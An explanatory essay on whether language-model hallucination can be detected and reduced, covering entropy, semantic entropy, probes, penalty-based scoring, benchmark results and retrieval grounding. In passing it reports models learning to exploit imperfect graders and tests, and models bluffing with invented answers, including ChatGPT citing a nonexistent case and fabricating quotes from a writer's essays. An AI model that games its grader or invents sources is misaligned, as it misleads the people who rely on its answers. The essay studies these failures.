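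*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where automatic checking works: mathematics, computer code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that a database can answer. These checks can still miss errors. Software tests, for example, run a program on a limited set of inputs, so a model can learn to write code that passes the tests but is still wrong.

Factual questions are the closest of these to invented citations. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on questions with known answers. When they gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, the model stopped abstaining. With no documents to consult, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3% and its correct answers from 32.1% to 36.7%, averaged over four test sets. When they instead gave "I don't know" a reward of 0, wrong answers fell to 20.5%, while correct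 answers stayed close to their original level, at 31.0%.

The model seems to have learned few new facts from the answer key, as expected when facts follow no rule. But it did learn to abstain, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It could hardly have learned this unless something inside it distinguished those questions from the others.

Most requests have no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, says this is true of "the vast majority of real-world tasks". In law, for example, software could check whether a cited case exists, but not whether it supports the argument. To train a model on such work, developers can have another model grade its answers against a list of criteria, but the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. In *Rubric Curriculum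 RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) warn that such graders are often imprecise, and that a model can learn to exploit their weaknesses instead of improving. A model trained this way learns what the grader accepts, which is only as close to the truth as the grader's judgement.

Truth therefore does play a part in training, contrary to Armendariz's claim, but only where someone can easily check the answers. When a lawyer types in a question, the model has no answer key, so any check on its answer has to come from its own computations or from an outside source.

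### Token probabilities

The easiest internal signal to read is the set of probabilities from which the program draws each token. Suppose a model is about to name a month, and only four months have any real probability. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If each is 0.25, it is 2 bits. A monitor that stops the model whenever entropy exceeds 1 bit would allow the answer in the first case and block it in the second. Armendariz discusses Sup AI, a company that bases its system on such probabilities and markets it as "the only AI that eliminates hallucinations".

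He objects that the probabilities measure "the model's certainty, not its correctness". He is right, since the month with a probability of 0.97 may be wrong. A monitor can also overstate the model's uncertainty. If a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the answer "Paris", 0.35 to "It's Paris" and 0.25 to "France's capital is Paris", the entropy over these answers is 1.56 bits, although they all name the same city.

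But Armendariz also concedes that low confidence "may indicate elevated divergence risk", which is hard to reconcile with "no internal signal". A signal can be useful without being infallible, so how well these signals separate wrong answers from right ones matters more than whether they ever fail.

Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random rating scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

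### Asking the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did early work on this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions in subjects including trivia, arithmetic and programming, then asked each model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples, and less so without them. The models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they first saw several of their other attempts at the same question.

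The probability a model assigns to its answer gives more information than the answer alone. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it said yes. A user would see the same "yes" whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99. Nobody recorded the probability of the answer Schwartz received.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. When trained on trivia, the models could still partly separate questions they would get right from those they would get wrong in mathematics, code and story completion, but their predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated there. To test whether the predictions reflected only how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two models of similar ability. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. *No Answer Needed*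 (2025) reports a similar pattern in newer models, where a signal learned from trivia questions carried over to other question sets better than rival methods did, except to school mathematics problems.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's stated confidence better or worse. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), ordinary training on right and wrong answers harms calibration. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to report doubt. The paper's remedy is to have the model state its confidence, q, and to subtract a penalty known as the Brier score:

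reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.9, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of 0.09. If it states 0.5, it scores 0.75 or −0.25, an average of 0.25. The average score is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. Models trained this way were much better calibrated, including on kinds of questions outside their training. Their stated confidence can therefore be used to flag likely errors after training, when there is no answer key.

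### Comparing repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model or similar tool to group answers that implied one another. They then computed entropy over the groups rather than the wordings. In a simple version that only counts the answers in each group, semantic entropy is 0.47 bits if nine answers agree and one differs, and 3.32 bits if all ten mean different things. The three answers about Paris would form a single group and have an entropy of zero.

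One of their questions was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. Llama 2 70B gave it a different role in nearly every sample, in cell movement, the exchange of genes between chromosomes, or fat metabolism. The disagreement between samples showed that the model did not have the answer.

Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so it does not depend on new questions resembling old ones. But it needs several answers to every question, and grouping them by meaning can go wrong. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers to a question about when a television service began.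 *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) lets answers belong partly to several groups, which makes the measure less sensitive to such judgements.

### Reading internal activity

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right.

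Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns in a model's internal activity that show whether it recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. They found the patterns in a base model, and altering them in the chat version changed how often it refused to answer. Assistant training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. Some philosophers deny that models literally know anything, but these findings do not require that they do.

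The most relevant probe for lawyers comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). It was trained to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers, including answers about landmark court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The probe learned to predict these labels from the internal activity of the model writing the answer. On Llama 3.3 70B it had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. It works while the model is writing and adds little computation.

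When the probe is set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine items, it catches about 70% of invented ones. If a brief contained 100 citations, 20 of them invented, the probe would flag 14 of the invented citations and 8 of the genuine ones. That would help a lawyer decide what to check first, but a lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would still file six invented cases. Obeso and colleagues consider the probe too unreliable for high-stakes use. Their labels were also imperfect. When they planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

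They also used the probe to make Llama abstain on a set of short factual questions. When Llama abstained often enough to meaningfully reduce its wrong answers, it also withheld about half of its correct ones.

### Whether probes work on new topics

Probes can score almost perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on questions from HaluEval, a standard collection of right and hallucinated answers. But *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. A score well below 0.5 means that a probe detects a real difference between right and hallucinated answers but tends to rank them in the wrong order.

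A probe can also score well without detecting errors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a benchmark for whether answers stick to supplied material. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the tasks that involved turning structured data into prose, and in about half of the other tasks. A rule that flagged every answer to a structured-data task, regardless of its content, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the leading detector.

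Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often, so the probe could not succeed using only an answer's length or style. They trained the probe only on trivia questions, using three small models, then tested it on other datasets.

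| Study | Training data | New test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Confidence Manifold* | common misconceptions | science, common sense, fact-checking | 0.39–0.66 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth | questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.48–0.55 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | trivia | HaluEval | 0.68–0.74 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | trivia | obscure people and things | 0.57–0.68 |
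| Obeso and colleagues | long factual answers and trivia | medical answers | 0.90–0.91 |
| Obeso and colleagues | long factual answers and trivia | mathematics | 0.88 |

Obeso and colleagues probably did best because they trained on long answers about many subjects. Unlike the other probes, theirs also slightly adjusted the network's own computations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that varied training data help. A probe trained on every kind of statement in that study did well on all of them, but it was not tested on a kind it had not seen.

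Wording alone clearly does not explain all transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the text of number comparisons, and it judged Spanish–English translations correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. Probes of Llama 2 trained on the same comparisons judged the translations correctly 97% of the time. Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe of a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over a simple baseline on new data, while probes of a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of theirs.

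It is less clear what the part of the signal that carries over between subjects represents. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where a model misjudged its own answer. One model, for example, answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and, when asked, judged this correct with a probability of 0.86. Lu took probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones in mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, and also did the reverse. When a wrong answer that the model had judged correct was paired with a right answer that it had judged wrong, the probes scored the wrong answer higher in 57% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model and the subject.

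These probes seem to have tracked what the model would endorse rather than what was true, which supports Armendariz's objection that a model can be certain without being correct. But Lu deliberately selected cases where the model's judgement conflicts with the truth. The two usually agree, which is why the probes are useful. Lu also used only simple linear probes and tested models of at most 14 billion parameters.

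### Errors from ignorance and errors from association

How well these methods work depends on why the model is wrong. When a model is asked the same question several times, its answers tend to vary if the corpus never gave the answer, as with Kalai's birthday, and to agree if the corpus often repeats a myth, such as the one about the brain. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that vary, and say it does not help when outputs are "systematically bad".

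In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences, each stating a fact about a named subject. When the model's completion was wrong, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

For some errors the change was small, which means the name had little effect on the answer. An example is a model that lacks information about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland. For other errors the change was larger than the average for correct answers. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is relying on a real association, because the two names often appear together, but that association is wrong for a question about his birthplace. This can happen even if the corpus doesn't contain the false statement.

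About 84% of the errors were like the one about Brenda Johnston. Token probability separated these from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, and the best probe reached 0.93. For errors like the one about Obama, token probability scored 0.49, no better than guessing, and the probe reached only 0.69. Armendariz's objection to monitoring therefore holds for errors of association, but most of the errors in this experiment did have an internal signal, contrary to his claim.

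Training a model to refuse had the same difficulty. After training on examples of ignorance, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also about 30% of those it had been answering correctly. After training on errors of association, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

A model can be confidently wrong even when it is able to give the right answer. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations about facts that a model could state correctly under other prompts, and found that the model produced 9% to 43% of them with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a share of 10% to 40%. These experiments all used open, mostly small models, so the proportions may differ in the most capable commercial ones.

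The frequency of each kind of error also varies with how well known the subject is. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least viewed group, 94% of the completions were errors of ignorance and 1% were errors of association. In the most viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%. Armendariz advises lawyers to be most careful where precedent is sparse. This is good advice for an unmonitored model, but monitoring is best at catching the errors of ignorance that are common there. The errors that got past a monitor would more often concern well-known people and cases, which readers are less likely to check.

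## Guessing, abstaining and the case that the problem is fixable

Armendariz's remaining premise is that language models choose their words partly at random. This explains few of their errors, because a model that lacks an answer guesses with or without that randomness. Suppose a model has no information about certain people's birthdays and gives all 365 dates almost the same probability, with 1 January very slightly ahead. Whether it draws a date at random for each person or always picks the likeliest, it will be wrong about roughly 364 people in 365.

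Sampling does make guesses easier to detect. Two random draws from this model agree about once in 365 times, so someone who asks twice and rejects conflicting answers will reject nearly all of its guesses. If the program always picks the most likely date, both answers will be 1 January and comparing them is useless. Asking twice also rejects some right answers. If a model gives the right date a probability of 0.6, two random draws will both be right only 36% of the time.

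A system that asks a model the same question twice and outputs "I don't know" when the answers conflict states fewer falsehoods without any change to the network. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers already have many such methods but too little reason to adopt them, because the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

### What a guess is worth

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and on average it scores higher unless it has no chance of being right. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

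In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine two similar models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B guesses wherever Model A would abstain. Model B gets the higher score on most current benchmarks, because some of its guesses are right and the wrong ones lose no points.

Two OpenAI models come close to this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

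Benchmark scores can affect a model's behaviour even if training never uses them as a reward. Developers compare versions of a model by their scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a version that abstains more will tend to look worse. If this is right, adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much, because a model that abstains will still score worse on all the others.

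Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations, drawn from four leaderboards, and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In that one, WildBench, language models grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The instructions tell them to give 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, which may include hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long, wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even in mathematics.

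One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration as well as accuracy, but a well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

The traditional remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to take points away for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then a model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

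p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so guessing always gives a better expected score than abstaining. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. A model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the penalty is 1, and loses 0.6 when the penalty is 3.

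The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. A wrong guess about an acronym is usually harmless, while overstating how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. If a lawyer thinks one invented citation does as much harm as 19 real ones do good, they should want a model to cite a case only when the case is at least 95% likely to be real.

Tests usually apply penalties only during scoring, so the model's input contains nothing about them. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question itself states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. A model could then use those rules to decide whether to guess or abstain.

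GPT-5-mini did adjust in this way. When the prompt stated that abstaining would earn nothing, it declined to answer only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instructions, so GPT-5-mini had ranked lower only because it abstained.

### Asking four models twice

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether grading by accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They used SimpleQA and four leading models from late 2025, without web search. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the method returned the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

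| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Each model's share of wrong answers is calculated as its accuracy minus its score at a penalty of 1, so it may be a point off because of rounding.

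With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Most people who rely on the answers would accept that trade. But on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, Gemini would fall from 71% to 61%, and the other three models would also score lower. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the check raises all four models' scores.

The check helped Claude Opus 4.5 least, removing a third of its errors. Opus already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so its remaining errors were probably ones it tended to repeat.

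When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the systems with two answers did better than the plain models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the procedure so that when the two answers conflicted, the model chose the better one instead of abstaining. Abstaining therefore still lowers accuracy, but a system that has the rule in its prompt can switch to guessing when only accuracy counts.

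Stating the rule also helped without a second answer. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four plain models scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

These models had presumably had little or no training on questions with stated penalties, so the experiment does not show whether training could correct their overconfidence. It shows which methods a leaderboard would favour, but not whether developers would build more reliable models if leaderboards changed.

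The best evidence about training itself comes from the much smaller Llama model in *TruthRL*, which gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers when the reward no longer deducted a point for "I don't know". The architecture was the same in both cases, so the reward must have caused the difference.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited in practice because people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Steven Schwartz did not tell ChatGPT that an invented case could lead to a $5,000 penalty, so a model that abstains only when the prompt mentions the stakes would not have helped him. The model would have needed to infer the stakes from his request for case law.

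### Whether a transformer can decline to answer

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a transformer must compute a next token and has no mechanism for withholding one. In their view, it makes no sense to say that developers reward it for guessing, because it can only produce plausible continuations.

They add that a transformer has no state of knowing or not knowing to consult. Its probabilities reflect how well a continuation fits the patterns in its training text. Where that text is sparse, the model fills the gap with something coherent. Training can teach it to output "I don't know", but it learns this as another pattern of text and will reproduce it only in contexts that resemble the training examples. They conclude that changes to scoring may make models guess less often but leave the cause unchanged. Their paper defends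 architectural inevitability in much more detail than Armendariz's, which appeared in the same month.

The first step of their argument, that the system must always produce text, is true but proves little, because that text can be "I don't know" rather than a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time and can still admit ignorance.

Ackermann and Emanuilov weaken their more important claim, that a model has nothing to consult, when they write that missing information does not register as absence but "registers as faint statistical traction". If a network's computations differ when its training text is sparse, training can link that difference to "I don't know". Abstaining is reasonable whether information is sparse, missing or contradictory, so the model does not need to distinguish these cases, which they argue it cannot do.

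They could reply that faint traction is a statistical quantity, not knowledge of one's own ignorance. That may be right, but the experiments with probes and repeated answers found signals that help to predict errors, and training can use those signals whether or not they count as knowledge.

The SimpleQA results offer a test that does not require looking inside the model. If nothing in GPT-5-mini's computations indicated whether it could answer correctly, it should do about as well on the questions it declines as on those it answers. It got 43% right when it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the test, but its right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions. So it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, assuming it did equally well both times on the questions it had already answered.

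Part of this difference may come from the wording of the questions. A model could learn that questions about the dates of minor officials are usually hard for it, without any signal about the particular official. That would fit Ackermann and Emanuilov's description of abstention as a learned pattern, but the model would still be abstaining on questions it tends to get wrong.

GPT-5-mini's abstention was still unreliable, since it was wrong on 57% of the questions it answered. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a learned habit of abstaining gives no guarantee, and it is likely to fail on errors of association, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. But their theory doesn't explain those errors well, because there is plenty of text about Obama.

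In experiments, an external checker called the Licensing Oracle blocked every false answer about rivers and philosophers. These results have been used to argue that incentives do not cause false output, because if they did, no such checker would be necessary. But the checker's success does not show that training cannot prevent most of the same errors.

### Closed-book results in 2026

More recent models better show how far errors can fall without documents or search. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries none.

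When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 in the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table also includes two older models from earlier editions of the leaderboard. All the models in the table ran at high or maximum reasoning settings.

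| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 66% | 1–4% | at least 32% | at most 64 |

For the first three models, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when Artificial Analysis tested it, but it answered more than a third of the questions wrongly and hardly ever declined to answer.

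The figures for Gemini 4 Argon are limits, worked out from two facts: its net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, and its "hallucination rate" is 4%. Artificial Analysis defines that rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not get right. A rate of 4% therefore means that Gemini gave wrong answers to about one in 25 of the questions it did not get right. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, because of the 21 questions in every hundred that it did not get right, it answered 12 wrongly.

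Anthropic and Google therefore seem to have reduced errors in different ways. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell by half while the share of declined or partly right answers stayed at about 9%. Fable 5.2 improved mostly by giving more right answers, though it was also less likely to answer wrongly when it lacked the right answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from the benchmark that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the improvement.

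Gemini 4 Argon makes very few errors but leaves about a third or more of the questions without a full answer. Fable 5.2 gets at least 13 more questions per hundred right. Some of that gap may be right answers that Gemini withheld and some may be facts it never learned, but the scores do not distinguish between them.

A model with little information can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards.

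Newer models are not always more cautious. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best net score but ranked fifteenth at avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Claude Mythos 5.1, from the next release, is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor on closed-book questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

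OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43 in an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but in the current one Fable 5.2 takes the top three places at different settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of Astra's launch announcement and found that OpenAI's own hallucination rate for the model changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Astra did much better than Sol in both versions, but such large revisions make these rates a poor basis for comparing companies.

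The independent results count heavily against the strongest version of the claim that the architecture makes false output inevitable. In about a year, the best closed-book models went from giving nearly as many wrong answers as right ones to giving more than six right answers for each wrong one. They presumably still predict tokens, since no developer has announced a change. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better incentives, because the companies also changed their data, the size of their models and the amount of reasoning before each answer, and they do not publish enough to separate the effects.

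### What benchmarks now reward

The scoring of major benchmarks has begun to change, but only in part. Artificial Analysis combines tests into an Intelligence Index, a single score that people often use to rank models. The index's nine tests now include the knowledge benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows. A developer that wants to lead this ranking therefore has some reason to discourage guessing.

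Developers have also started to report scores that penalize wrong answers. Anthropic uses correct minus incorrect answers as its main measure on closed-book tests, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of its 2026 system cards. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of two models, has a separate heading for factuality, alongside coding and computer use.

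This falls short of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. They wanted an explicit penalty for wrong answers on all the main tests of mathematics, science and programming, so that a model could not make up for guessing on one test by scoring well on the others. FrontierCode, another test in the index, grades a model on whether a software project's maintainers would accept its change. They would accept neither a faulty change nor an honest report that the model could not find a solution, so the two score the same.

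A legal benchmark from Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey has gone further. It tests models on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. In the latest version, graders compare each piece of work with the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model can no longer pass by inventing a detail that makes a memo look complete. But zero is the lowest possible score, so a model that would fail without the detail loses nothing by inventing it.

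Even when a benchmark deducts points for wrong answers, the size of the penalty matters. A penalty of 1 point makes it worthwhile to answer with a 51% chance of being right, which is far too low for a citation in a court filing. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.2's current answers would score −29, below a model that declined every question. If Gemini 4 Argon gets 60% of the questions right, which is within its possible range, it would get about 1.6% wrong and score about 46. These scores are not predictions of how the two would perform, because Fable 5.2 might abstain more if its prompt stated the higher penalty. But a law firm choosing a model for research should set the penalty according to how much a false answer would harm it, then recalculate the ranking.

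## What it means to ground an answer in a source

A model that declines to answer avoids a falsehood but leaves the lawyer without a case to cite. Armendariz recommends re-grounding the model's output in outside sources, which could supply what the model lacks. He never defines grounding, and no one can judge the recommendation without a definition. An answer is grounded if an identified source supports every claim in it.

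A grounded answer may still be false, because the source may be wrong. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. If a model repeats the sentence and cites the article it came from, its answer is grounded but false.

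| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | A model retrieves Judge Castel's order and reports, citing it, that he imposed a $5,000 penalty. | A model repeats the claim about Peano and cites the article. |
| Not grounded | A model with no information about a woman's birthday guesses the right date. | ChatGPT cites *Varghese*, a decision that does not exist. |

The same sentence can belong in either row. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". There is good reason to believe this if the figure comes from a calibrated instrument, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake, but almost no reason if a model outputs it because laboratory reports tend to contain such numbers, even if the figure happens to be right.

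*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) defines a hallucination as a claim that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable content, whether or not the claim is true. By this definition, the lucky birthday guess is a hallucination, and a mistake that reliable reference works share is not. This is an odd use of the word, but support is often easier to check than truth. A reader can open the cited article, see whether it supports the claim, and then consider separately how far to trust the article.

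### Using what is needed and adding nothing

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2024) define a model as truly grounding its response if it uses all the necessary knowledge in the supplied text and stays within the limits of that knowledge. This is stricter than the test researchers have often used, which checks whether the response contains the right answer. The paper argues that a response can pass that test even if the rest of it is invented.

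Suppose a company gives a model a candidate's résumé and asks about her qualifications. A response that leaves out an important qualification underrates her, and one that adds an achievement from the model's weights overrates her. To measure both faults, Lee and colleagues split texts into "atomic facts". "Napoleon is a French general", for example, becomes "Napoleon is French" and "Napoleon is a general". They then calculate two shares and combine them:

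precision = share of the response's facts that the supplied text contains

recall = share of the necessary facts that the response contains

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a response states five facts about the candidate and four of them are in the résumé, its precision is 0.8. If it includes three of the four facts needed to answer the question, its recall is 0.75, and the combined score is about 0.77.

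Lee and colleagues also had people alter facts in some of the supplied passages, to see whether models relied on the passage or on their weights. A model did well on this test if it repeated the altered fact instead of giving the true one. This is the right way to measure grounding, but it shows that a grounded answer can be false.

The requirement to use everything necessary matters in law, where a summary can mislead by leaving out an exception. But it applies only to the text the model receives. If a search finds a court decision but misses a later one that overruled it, a response based on the overruled decision can still get a perfect score.

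### Retrieval before writing

Retrieval gives the model a source before it writes. Before anyone asks a question, software splits a collection, such as a database of judgments, into passages. A small neural network called an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The software stores the vectors in an index, along with each passage's text and origin.

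When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the software searches for the passages with the most similar vectors. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector, q, and a passage's vector, d:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 and a passage at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.80, so the first ranks higher. Many systems then rank the top passages again with a slower model that reads each one together with the question.

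The software inserts the best passages into the language model's input, usually with labels and an instruction to answer from them. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) inserted five passages for each question in a test about American rivers. The model predicts its answer token by token as usual, but the passages make some continuations much more probable. To cite a source, it outputs a passage's label, which it predicts the same way as the rest of the answer. Software can easily confirm that the label belongs to one of the inserted passages, but confirming that the passage supports the sentence citing it is much harder.

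Grounding is well suited to arbitrary facts, such as which case appears on a given page, because a model with the page in its input only needs to read it, though it may misread the text.

The search can also return nothing useful. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when a system appears to consult a source but the source does not constrain the answer. An outdated index may return a record from the wrong time, or a record may be split between two passages. A passage may also rank highly because its wording resembles the question, even though it does not contain the answer.

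*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses an extreme example from 2025. The writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which ones to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it praised them and quoted lines she had never written.

### Checking after writing

A system can also compare an answer with a source after the model has written the answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle does this before the user sees the answer. It retrieves relevant facts and has a language model write a response from them. Other software then splits the response into three-part claims, such as "Colorado River, length, 2,334 km".

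The Oracle looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the same three-part form. The graph about rivers had 118,047 entries, mostly from a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. The Oracle also tests each claim against seven rules, including that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the system withholds the whole response and outputs "I don't know".

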